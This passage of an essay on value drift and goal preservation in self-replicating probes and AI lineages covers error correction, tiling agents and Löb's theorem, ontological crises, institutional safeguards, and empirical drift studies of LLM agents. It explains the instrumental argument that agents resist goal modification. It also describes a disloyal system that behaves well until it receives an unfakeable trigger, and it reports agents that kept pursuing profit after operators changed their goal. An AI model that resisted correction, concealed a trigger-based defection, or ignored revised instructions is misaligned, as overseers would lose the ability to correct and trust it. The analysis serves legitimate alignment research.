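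The limit therefore needs the same accurate copying and regular repair as the rest of the program. Ellery also wants the designers to use error correction to stop evolution altogether, an option that Ellery and Eiben (2019) discuss in *To evolve or not to evolve?* in light of the risk of runaway replication. If error correction does stop evolution, a counter adds little protection against random mutation. It could still help if the original program had a mistake that made it build too many machines, since error correction would preserve that mistake.

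A lineage could instead rely on its members to find and destroy altered copies. The best time to do this is before a child leaves its parent's factory, while it cannot escape. Later, police probes could not catch a runaway line on an expanding front, which is the same problem Wiley sees for predators. A police probe would also be a predator itself, with a rule about which machines to attack, and a fault in that rule could make it attack faithful copies.

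Chen and colleagues warn against programming probes to stop gathering materials once they have changed too much to recognise the originals as their own kind. They argue that linking recognition to gathering makes it more likely that one mutation will affect both and produce a predator that eats only the originals. In the paper's model, such predators hold down the total number of probes, which Chen and colleagues regard as the worse outcome because a fleet is supposed to grow. Makers who care about the first program should prefer these predators, because they depend on the originals and leave some of them alive, whereas mutants with a broader diet drive the originals to extinction.

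All of these checks compare a machine with a stored standard, so they only detect changes in what the standard covers. Ellery would keep the probe's control system in read-only memory so that learning could not change its instructions. But he writes in the same article that adapting to the conditions at each star requires learning or evolution, and a test of the stored program would not cover what a probe had learned.

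## Why an agent would keep its goals, and whether it can vouch for its successors

The safeguards described so far come from designers, and a machine can run them without understanding what they protect. A machine that pursues a goal might also protect that goal for its own reasons. This would support the fourth premise of the persistence argument, that goals survive learning and redesign, because each generation would protect its goals even long after the designers were gone. But the machine would need a reason to keep its goals and a way to tell whether a successor it built would share them.

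### Judging a change of goals by present goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores every possible outcome, and the system chooses the actions it expects to score highest. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes Omohundro's example, in which an arsonist changes a book-loving agent's utility function so that the agent enjoys burning books. If the agent foresees the change, it will go to great lengths to stop the arsonist, because it knows that its future self would destroy the books it now wants to collect.

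The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a general version of the argument, which runs as follows:

- An agent wants some outcome in the future.
- What it does in the future will depend on the goals it has then.
- If its goals change, it will probably do less to bring about the outcome it wants now.
- It judges every option, including changes to itself, by its present goals.
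- So it has a reason to prevent the change.

The argument covers only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. A probe whose final goal is to survey planets will still switch from mining one asteroid to a better one. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping final goals is in a sense more basic than survival. The probe could accept its own destruction if an exact duplicate continued the survey, but surviving with a different goal would not help the survey.

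*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* reaches the same conclusion for an agent whose only aim is to maximise its utility function and which is intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function. The need for prediction is a serious limit, because an agent that doesn't foresee that a repair will change its goals has no reason to refuse it.

The argument also applies to whatever goals the agent has at the time. If an accident alters the goal in generation 500, generation 501 has as much reason to defend the altered goal as generation 499 had to defend the original. Tomasik expects that even if a future civilisation learns to preserve its goals, they may already have drifted so far that people today would find them almost completely alien.

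None of this applies to a machine that only executes a program. The PlugX worm deleted itself when it received the right command, although a program with the goal of spying would have had a reason to ignore it. Von Neumann's replicator copies an altered unit D′ just as it copies the original D, because no part of it compares outcomes. For machines like these, the designers have to supply everything that preserves the goal.

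### When an agent would change its own goals

Both Omohundro and Bostrom admit exceptions. Bostrom lists four.

An agent may gain by changing its goals if others can see the change. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy a probe's telescopes unless the probe hands over its fuel. If the probe rewrites its goals so that giving in to threats counts as a disaster, and can prove this to the rival, the threat becomes pointless. Similarly, if the probe adopts keeping promises as a final goal, it could gain partners who would otherwise not trust it.

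An agent may also have reason to change its goals if other agents have preferences about them, which it may want to satisfy or frustrate. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Parts of its utility function may also take more storage and processing than they are worth. A probe might delete a long set of rules about how to treat living things if it thought it had almost no chance of meeting any.

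Bostrom adds two cases in footnotes. An agent that adopts a new picture of what the world consists of may have to restate its goals in the new terms, which is a problem related to learning. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose might adopt a goal of helping them, because this would be evidence that they had adopted a goal of helping it. But it could get the same result by acting as if it had the new goal, without changing its actual goals.

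In most of these cases the agent approves of the change based on its present goals, so the change isn't value drift, which is a change the agent would not have approved under its earlier goals. The change can still defeat the persistence argument, because a first agent may approve a second with slightly different goals, and the second may approve a third that the first might have rejected. This could happen with the deleted rules about living things. The first probe deletes them because it expects to find no life on its own journey. If a descendant finds life a million years later, it will have no rules for protecting that life and no reason to restore them.

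### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that an agent must preserve its goals to be rational. They dispute an argument based on instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. This kind of rationality applies to how an agent pursues the ends it has, not to which ends it should have.

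In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all that day without pressing the button, and on the second day she no longer has the goal and stops. She worked towards the goal for as long as she had it, so according to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

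A critic might reply that pressing the button was itself a means, and that Marian neglected it while she still wanted the wall to be blue. The paper accepts that an agent normally can't throw away the means it will need later, but claims that "this is not true when the means in question is the goal itself". An agent that abandons its goal fails to achieve it only after the goal has stopped being its own. The critic answers that irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means to a goal, not in failing to achieve it, and that Marian fails to take those means on the first day, when she lets the goal go.

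The critic seems to be right if Marian simply wants a blue wall. If she had expected to be ill on the second day, she would have had a reason to hire a painter, and she is in effect relying on her future self to be that painter. The paper's argument works better if she wants a blue wall only as long as she still wants one. Some goals are like that. For example, people who plan to eat cake tomorrow usually don't mind if they lose their appetite for it overnight.

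The paper denies only that abandoning a goal is irrational, whereas the persistence argument depends on what machines will do. Southan says in the same discussion that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, because it normally makes success more likely, and that a superintelligence might have other reasons to keep its goals.

What a machine does depends on how its designers build it to score the future. Another commenter contrasts two rules, where s_t is the state of the world at time t, V_0 is the machine's present scoring of outcomes, and V_t is whatever scoring it will use at time t:

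maximise the expected total of V_0(s_t)

maximise the expected total of V_t(s_t)

Suppose a probe expects to survey 100 planets in the next thousand years and scores one point for each. It could rewrite itself to score one point for every second it sits still. A probe that judges the rewrite by its present scoring refuses, because its expected total would fall from 100 to 0. If it instead counted points by the scoring it would have afterwards, it would expect the total to rise from 100 to about 30 billion, so it would accept the rewrite and never survey anything again.

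A machine could also ignore how a changed goal would affect its later actions, or care only about the immediate results of what it does. Either way, it would have no particular reason to keep or change its goals. So goal preservation depends on a design in which the machine looks ahead and judges what it foresees by its present standards. That is a natural design for a long mission, but not the only one. The commenter also notes that attempts to describe a useful machine that is indifferent to changes in its goals have not yet produced a satisfying formula.

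### Proving that a successor will be safe

An agent that wants to keep its goals still has to check any successor it builds, and proof would be the strongest kind of check. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI which doesn't prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong over a billion successive self-modifications, because each one carries a risk of failure. Even if that risk were one in a million per change, the chance of getting through all billion would be about e^(−1000), which is effectively zero. A 99 per cent chance of success would require a risk of at most about one in 100 billion per change.

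Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve further agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains trust between such agents as the ability to prove that any conclusion a later agent reaches will be true.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action will keep its goal, G, safe. It does its proofs in a theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and T includes ordinary arithmetic. The agent is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. If □P means "T proves P", the parent can read the successor's program and establish that the successor will take an action c only if

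□(c keeps G safe)

To approve the successor, the parent needs to know that c really does keep G safe. So it needs one more step, for every action c that the successor might take:

□(c keeps G safe) → (c keeps G safe)

The parent needs a general assurance that whatever T proves about the successor's actions is true. If it knew in advance what the successor would do, it could check the proofs itself and wouldn't need this assurance. But the successor will work on moons that the parent has never seen, and may be better at finding proofs.

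T cannot prove this extra step for every action, even though anyone who relies on T presumably believes what T proves. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if T proves □P → P, then T also proves P. If the parent could prove the extra step for every action, it could therefore prove that every action keeps G safe, even destroying everything it was supposed to protect, and its proofs could not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

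The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves □P → P, and let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then P". Gödel showed how to write sentences of this kind in arithmetic.

1. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, because T can verify any proof in T. Putting the two together gives a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves □S → □P.
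2. Since T proves □P → P, it also proves □S → P.
3. But □S → P is just what S states, so T has proved S.
4. T can verify that proof as well, so it proves □S, and with step 2 it proves P.

Löb's theorem applies to any statement P. If P is "0 = 1", the theorem yields Gödel's earlier result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A machine with limited time and memory has the same problem, because versions of Löb's theorem also hold for proofs of limited length.

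### A chain of weaker theories

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust one that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor in this way.

Each generation in the chain uses up one level and the last can't reproduce, as with Ellery's row of removable memory cells. A line of probes crossing the galaxy on Kowald's figures would need to start at about T₂₀,₀₀₀, and a lineage meant to last a trillion years would need about a billion levels. Starting that high wouldn't require a long program, since a short one can list the axioms of a theory at any level. If the first machine used a theory that combined all the numbered theories, it could put off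 choosing a number, because it could approve a successor at any level. But its successor would have a definite number, and the countdown would begin there.

The more serious problem is that every successor can prove less than its parent. The missing theorems probably have little to do with mining or navigation, so their loss might never affect a probe. But a lineage meant to improve itself would be giving its cleverer machines steadily weaker proof systems. It would also use up levels much faster if it needed a new one for every redesign of its software.

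Researchers have found ways to use the same theory in every generation. In one of them, the theory contains a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. If the theory proves that something is true of κ, an agent using it may assume that the same thing is true of κ − 1, provided κ is greater than zero. The parent tries to show that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. It checks the first step directly. Because the successor will act only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, the parent may conclude that nothing will go wrong for the remaining κ − 1 steps. This covers all κ steps, so the parent can approve a successor that uses exactly the same theory and rule.

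A mathematician outside the system can see that the result holds whatever ordinary number κ stands for, but the machines can't draw that conclusion themselves. They can work only with goals that their designers have expressed in terms of κ, and they never prove that the lineage is permanently safe.

Loosening the limits on self-trust too far would be dangerous. Suppose each agent in an endless series wants somebody to press a button eventually. It can press the button now or leave the job to a successor with the same goal. If it can prove that the successor will ensure the button gets pressed, leaving the job to the successor satisfies its goal just as well. Every agent can reason this way, so nobody ever presses the button. A rule that prefers acting early would prevent this. So would a deadline, because the last agent before it couldn't leave the job to a successor. The κ method also prevents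 it, because an agent with zero steps left can't truthfully claim that a successor will press the button in time.

More simply, the parent can list actions it has already proved safe and build a successor that can do nothing else. The parent then doesn't need to trust T in general. But the successor is limited to what the parent thought of, which is a severe restriction for a probe going somewhere unexplored.

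### Trust without certainty

Engineers rarely demand proof in this sense, and an agent that accepts a very high probability may not need it. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would tile.

Self-reference causes difficulties for probabilities as well. Suppose an agent knows its own probabilities exactly, and consider the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent gives it less than half, the sentence is true, and the agent would have to be certain of it. If the agent gives it half or more, the sentence is false, and the agent would have to reject it. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that the contradiction disappears if the agent is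 very slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. If its probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent can be certain that it does, however close the numbers are, as long as it is never certain of the exact value. They proved that such a system of probabilities exists but gave no practical way to calculate it.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A computer can run it, but far too slowly for it to be useful. In the long run, the procedure comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. If it is given the information that its later probability for a statement will be at least 90 per cent, it assigns the statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more now.

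Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. A simple case shows how such an agent might trust a successor without proving that the successor's reasoning is sound. Suppose a probe must choose between two mining sites on a distant moon, and has an even chance of picking the better one if it chooses from home. If it expects a successor that has inspected both sites to pick correctly nine times in ten, and the successor scores the outcomes in the same way, the probe does better by its own standards if it lets the successor decide.

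This kind of trust is easier to get than proof, but it brings back Yudkowsky's problem of accumulating risk. Over 20,000 generations, a 99 per cent chance that no redesign goes wrong requires a risk of about one in two million per redesign. But Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If the first redesign had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and every later one had half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent forever. The risk might fall like this for a while if each generation got better at checking its successors, though it is hard to believe that it would keep halving for 20,000 generations. A lineage could also redesign itself rarely, or keep the original version to judge each proposed change, so that a mistake would not have to be permanent.

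Proof doesn't remove all the risk either, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A proof about a program assumes that the hardware will run it correctly and that G expresses what the makers wanted. Tomasik doubts that machines will be able to prove their updates correct, since the most plausible route to advanced AI at present is learning systems that are often hard to interpret. He suspects that the easier a system is to prove things about, the less it can learn. The parent may also be less intelligent than the successor it has to judge.

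### What a parent needs to know about an exact copy

Much of this difficulty comes from redesigning the successor. A parent that builds a successor with the same program, memory and goals can compare it with itself bit by bit, which requires no theory of truth. Error correction can keep the chance of a lasting difference extremely small, as in the scheme with 25 copies.

Löb's theorem still prevents the parent from proving in T that everything its copy concludes will be true, but it also prevents the parent from proving this about its own future conclusions. An agent that insisted on such a proof would have to stop operating as well as refuse to reproduce. If it relies on its own future reasoning, it has equally good reason to rely on an exact copy in the same situation. Designers could therefore let the agent build exact copies without a proof, and demand much stronger evidence before it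 builds anything new. An exact copy is no worse than its parent, but it would inherit any flaw in the parent's reasoning.

So an agent's wish to keep its goals doesn't guarantee that a redesigned successor will share them. A lineage of exact copies may not need a guarantee, but it would have to give up inherited improvements, and each copy could still change once it began to learn. One compromise is to copy the goals exactly and let everything else improve. The parent would then have to establish something much narrower than general soundness, such as that a new mining program can't write to the memory where the goals are stored. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, suggests that designers might build AI systems whose values are small, modular, redundantly stored and insulated from changes elsewhere. But he points out that in larger and more complex systems a great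 many parts influence behavior, which makes it harder to isolate the ones that hold the system's values.

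## How goals can change through learning and interpretation

Exact copying protects the record of a machine's goals, but the machine may still stop pursuing them. If its program makes it learn, any resulting change to its goals is a correct result of running that program, so the repair system will preserve the change.

### Goals in one place and goals spread across habits

Suppose a machine keeps its goal in a separate scoring rule, U, and its knowledge in a model of the world, which gives the probability P(z | a) that action a leads to outcome z. It picks the action that maximises

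the sum over all outcomes z of P(z | a) × U(z)

Learning improves P and leaves U alone, so preserving the goal is largely a matter of preserving a file.

Some machines have no separate file that lists their goals. Suppose a probe's makers wanted it to leave living things unharmed, but its training gave it only three habits that usually have this effect. It avoids drilling in warm, wet ground, slows down near anything that moves, and hesitates before heating unfamiliar chemicals. On 400 lifeless moons in a row, avoiding warm, wet ground delays its work and brings no benefit, so its learning rule gradually weakens that habit. The next moon has microbes in its warm mud, and the probe drills there. Its behaviour has changed without any edit to a stored "protect life" goal, because it never had one. Today's language models are closer to this design than to one with a goal file, since training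 adjusts billions of numbers together and none of them is a separate list of goals.

People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Forethought suggests that natural selection favoured this flexibility. Like digger wasps, people pursue things that tended to lead to descendants, and the most useful things to pursue varied with circumstances. If training gave an AI system an explicit goal almost identical to what the training rewarded, there would be much less reason for training to make that goal changeable. This is a fair reason to expect an AI system's goals to drift less than people's, but it depends on designers understanding how training forms goals.

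Even a separate scoring rule, U, depends on other parts of the machine. U scores outcomes, but a learned part, h, has to work out from the sensor readings, x, which outcome has occurred. The machine in effect pursues U(h(x)), so a change in h can redirect it even if U stays the same. For example, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excluded Pluto. A probe instructed to survey every planet, using a catalogue that followed current astronomy, would have stopped visiting bodies like Pluto that year.

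### When a better theory leaves out what the goal refers to

In an extreme case, learning can leave an agent unable to tell what its goal requires. This happens when the goal refers to things in the agent's ontology, which is its model of what the world consists of, and the agent then adopts a better model that doesn't contain them. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

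His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all. The agent now predicts the world more accurately, but it can't work out which states of the world have the right temperature.

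Physicists dealt with this problem by redefining temperature in terms of energy and entropy, so the agent could probably do the same. Other goals might have no good equivalent. Before the late eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. A machine built to collect phlogiston would have no obvious way to continue after it learned about oxygen.

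Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which exist whatever theory the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the readings are only a stand-in for it. An agent whose goal was a certain thermometer reading could tamper with the thermometer.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U score the states in the old model. The agent needs a map, φ, that matches each state s in the new model with a state in the old one, or with a mixture of several. It can then score the new states by

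new score of s = U(φ(s))

and take the average if φ(s) is a mixture. To find φ, the agent looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If it translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as if it had stayed in the first model. Matching states should also produce the same sensor readings.

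De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still goes to the right end, which is the desired result.

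But suppose the agent's goal had been to stand on the third square from the left. The same map would give the new fourth square a score of 1 and the new third square about 0.5, so the agent would stand on the fourth. That is correct if the makers meant the square next to the right end, and wrong if they meant two steps from the left end. In a corridor of four squares these are the same place, so the makers never had to say which they meant. Copying the original goal perfectly wouldn't settle the question, because the original goal doesn't specify which square they meant in a longer corridor.

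De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. A lineage that keeps doing science might face such a crisis after every major discovery. It isn't clear that a poor translation counts as value drift, since it may be neither good nor bad by the standard of the earlier goals.

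### Waking an original copy to judge

Forethought accepts that individual AI systems might sometimes drift, and considers how an institution could keep its goals anyway. In a difficult case, the institution could start a fresh copy of a mind it has stored as a record of its founding goals, tell the copy only what it needs to know, and ask it for a decision. The copy would not have spent centuries doing other work that might have changed it.

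The systems that do the everyday work need experience, so the institution can't constantly reset all of them. It can reset those whose tasks don't require a long memory, and have less experienced systems supervise the rest. A supervisor might not understand every decision an experienced system makes, but it could still block anything obviously disastrous.

The main drawback is that the judge is ignorant. To rule on a dispute in the millionth year, it might have to learn a great deal of history and science, which could change its goals too. Teaching it a new physics would put it through the same ontological crisis as everyone else. Whoever writes the briefing can also influence the decision. Distance is another problem for a spacefaring lineage. A probe 100 light years away would wait 200 years for a ruling from a central judge, so it would have to carry its own. Judges in different places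 might then interpret the same goal differently.

Repeatedly waking and resetting AI systems could also be seriously wrong if they have experiences that matter morally. Forethought raises this possibility but leaves it open, partly because it also wants to know what unscrupulous people could do.

### Comparing independent copies

The institution could activate many copies of the judge and give each one a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could then discuss the case and vote. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching a decision that went against the original goals, a majority would do so about once in 3,400 cases.

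As with stored bits, voting among copies protects only against independent errors. An argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, because they all started as the same mind. Copies with different histories are less likely to be misled by the same argument, but those histories may also have given them slightly different goals.

Forethought suggests other warning signs. One is that the copies reach different decisions depending on the order in which they heard the arguments, although they agree the order shouldn't matter. Another is that a less informed copy, given an accurate summary of a more informed copy's current goals, is confident that these goals break a rule that was never supposed to be broken.

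The second test could also reject real progress. A medieval doctor who heard that modern surgeons take healthy kidneys from healthy people would probably conclude that they had betrayed medicine. The doctor would need to learn about transplants to judge them fairly, but the institution is trying to limit learning. So besides having to run everything many times, the institution would sometimes turn down changes its founders would have welcomed.

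Forethought would also have the institution test its systems in simulated emergencies. But a disloyal system might behave well until it received a signal that its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. Forethought proposes supervising the system closely whenever such an input appears and inspecting its internal computations for hidden intentions, though it is quite unsure how readable those computations will be.

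### Refusing to investigate

The copies might keep disagreeing, or a particular argument might corrupt every copy that heard it. Forethought says that a sufficiently cautious institution could then choose an inferior option that was definitely not catastrophic, and build simple AI systems to recognise the dangerous argument and keep everyone away from it. An even more cautious institution could forbid all reasoning that could plausibly change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological and social change, so that it never faced a case its founders hadn't considered.

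Complete stagnation is the most effective of the three remedies, but it also has the most serious drawbacks. An institution that forbids moral argument can't discover that its founders made a moral mistake. If it stops technological progress before it can travel between the stars, it will be trapped on a planet that the Sun is likely to consume in 7 to 8 billion years. It could therefore last a million years, but not a trillion.

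It may also be hard to know in advance which inquiries are risky. Physicists trying to explain the light from hot objects ended up with quantum theory, the source of de Blanc's crisis. Forethought doubts that purely technological progress would cause much drift, but a probe can't avoid learning about unfamiliar moons. Even if it refused to read philosophy, it might drill into some odd chemistry and have to decide whether it counts as alive.

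Forethought concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could effectively eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. That seems reasonable for an institution that stays on one planet and accepts the drawbacks. It seems less plausible for a lineage of machines that keeps exploring, because exploration exposes it to the new situations that the institution would be trying to avoid.

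### Civilisations with no single goal to preserve

Tomasik is more doubtful, although he starts with an argument for goal preservation. He argues that goal preservation, unlike drift, tends to persist once it begins. He compares it to a hole on a golf course, where a ball rolling at random may eventually fall in and then stay there until something knocks it out.

He mainly doubts that an advanced civilisation would have a single goal to preserve. AI may develop as a society of many interacting systems that pursue their own ends, as people do in an economy. There would then be no single file of goals to copy, and no original mind that could speak for the whole. Even a world government's values would keep changing as its society changed. Today, an election can reverse a country's policy without any voter changing their mind, because different people turned out to vote.

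Tomasik also points out that software is much easier to edit than brains. People everywhere have similar brains, which evolve slowly, and this has probably helped keep some human values stable. An AI system's goals and structure could change radically in a short time, so advanced AI might make values drift faster than they do now unless somebody works hard to prevent it.

He considers goal preservation especially difficult in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow rapidly. If the difference between two copies of a mind doubled every day, an initial gap of one part in 10^15 would become as large as the whole in about 50 days. The copies might then make different decisions for reasons that nobody could trace. Resetting them would remove the difference, but a society can't be reset without losing everything it has done since the last reset.

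Keeping a human in charge might not help either. Tomasik imagines asking a human mind to approve the policies of a galaxy-wide network that knows vastly more than any person could, when voters already struggle to understand much simpler societies. He thinks a central government might preserve its goals by giving every AI system the same values and watching for rebellion. Totalitarian states have tried something similar with moderate but short-lived success, and software would make the surveillance cheaper. He is unsure, but leans towards thinking that goals are hard to preserve in the long run.

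Tomasik and Forethought disagree less than they seem to. Forethought asks how much stability a powerful institution could achieve with enough effort, while Tomasik asks whether a future civilisation will achieve it. A society that never becomes a unified institution could drift indefinitely, even if every technique Forethought describes would work.

### Ellen's objection and Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, had earlier proposed a way for probes to spread quickly and still serve a good purpose. They would colonise as fast as possible and start producing welfare only after reaching the most distant galaxies they could. The extra instructions might add one part in a billion to a probe's stored information, and error correction would keep them intact during the journey.

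Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of AI control, objected in an online exchange that this couldn't work for an advanced AI, because it would learn new code for turning inputs into outputs and its interactions with the world would introduce errors it couldn't detect or correct. Shulman replied that Ellen was overstating the role of error-correcting codes in the argument. He said the codes keep the same programs available for eons, so they can evaluate things, including later changes. The codes don't cover every change that learning might cause, he said, but such changes could leave a system's good or terrible properties in place for other reasons.

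Ellen saw a contradiction in this. A probe adaptable enough to settle unfamiliar worlds will produce new code, and comparing it with the original won't show whether it is safe. A bit-by-bit comparison would indeed fail, but Shulman's proposal doesn't need one. A preserved program could check whether new code meets a specification, as an engineer can check a bridge that someone else designed. However, the program must understand what the new code will do, which is the same problem that Forethought's restored judges face.

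Forrest Landry, whose ideas Ellen draws on, also objected to Shulman's delayed instructions. He argued that a short directive that did nothing for millions of years might have little influence over a huge system that had been optimising for speed all that time. The system might not detect when the directive should take effect, or might have made it ineffective by then. This objection is good if the directive has to work through behaviour the probe developed while spreading, but weaker if the directive starts a preserved program with the authority to replace the current one.

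Ellen argues more broadly that any method of keeping an AI system aligned with its goals has to work as a control loop. The system detects or predicts the effects of its actions, compares them with what it is supposed to achieve, and corrects the difference. But it can model only a small part of the world, and its own components have far more effects than it can track. Checking takes time, and feedback may amplify a small effect before any correction arrives. Adding components to monitor the existing ones creates further effects that also need monitoring. He concludes that no combination of error-correction methods can make such a system safe in the long term.

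The premises are plausible, but they don't establish the conclusion. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without tracking individual air molecules, because many effects cancel out or don't matter to the goal. Ellen himself says the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control, and his informal argument doesn't measure either. A side effect also isn't a change of goal, since a probe that accidentally contaminates a moon may still have the goal of keeping moons clean.

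Ellen's argument becomes more relevant to goals if unnoticed effects influence which components get copied, because selection could then change the system in ways it did not choose. One critic answered that an AI system that shared human values and controlled its surroundings would notice this danger and choose a design that avoided it. Ellen replied that this assumes control that he considers impossible. Neither has shown how much control such a system would have.

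### Trading agents under pressure

Researchers have begun to measure drift in language-model agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act over many steps. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage the investments of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Each agent's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. The simulation divided the shares into two groups so that an agent could not both cut emissions and maximise profit.

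The drift score compares each run with a baseline run in which nothing pushed the agent off course. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, its score was 0.2. A score of 1 would mean complete drift. The team ran every test 20 times with different random events.

In some tests, the agents received news reports and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct order to switch. After 30 simulated quarters, agents given a simple statement of their goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. Telling them that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other one completely reduced drift substantially in every case.

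In other tests, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to cutting emissions, much as a probe might have to mine for centuries before it can explore. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps, but in the hardest tests it was slightly too slow to sell the shares it had bought for profit.

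Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' earlier responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense examples. This suggests that the agents were imitating what they had apparently done before. The team considers this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

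*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, the newer models all kept to their goal for 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models continue from a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and many of them drifted too. Some stated the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the shares that GPT-4o mini had wrongly bought. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

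In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the standing instructions after 15 steps, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the latter without extended reasoning) consistently kept pursuing profit. An agent that follows its own record can therefore drift from its current goal or keep pursuing one that its operators have replaced. In a lineage where parents pass on their memories, a child could inherit its parent's drift through the parent's logs, even if its stored instructions were perfect.

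### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training one AI model on another's output can also pass on traits by accident. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment in four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
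2. They have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on those responses.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes shares the teacher model's preference, even though it was trained only on numbers. The effect is most consistent when both derive from the same original model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering training data by its meaning may therefore not be enough to control what a student inherits.

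Later work suggests that the effect is real but depends heavily on how the student model is trained and tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 number sequences each using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method reduces the computation needed for training by freezing a model's existing weights and learning a small correction to add to them. The "rank" determines how complex the correction can be. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent before training to 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but was only 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also nearly disappeared at rank 32 when they left out the model's usual opening instructions during the test, and only 12.9 per cent of answers mentioned wolves.

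This may not explain every case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't give details of its method. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as apparently brittle.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how numbers can carry a preference from one model to another. Telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes even the numbers it produces. A student model that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift and also starts to talk about cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Different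 models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why the preference rarely passes between them.

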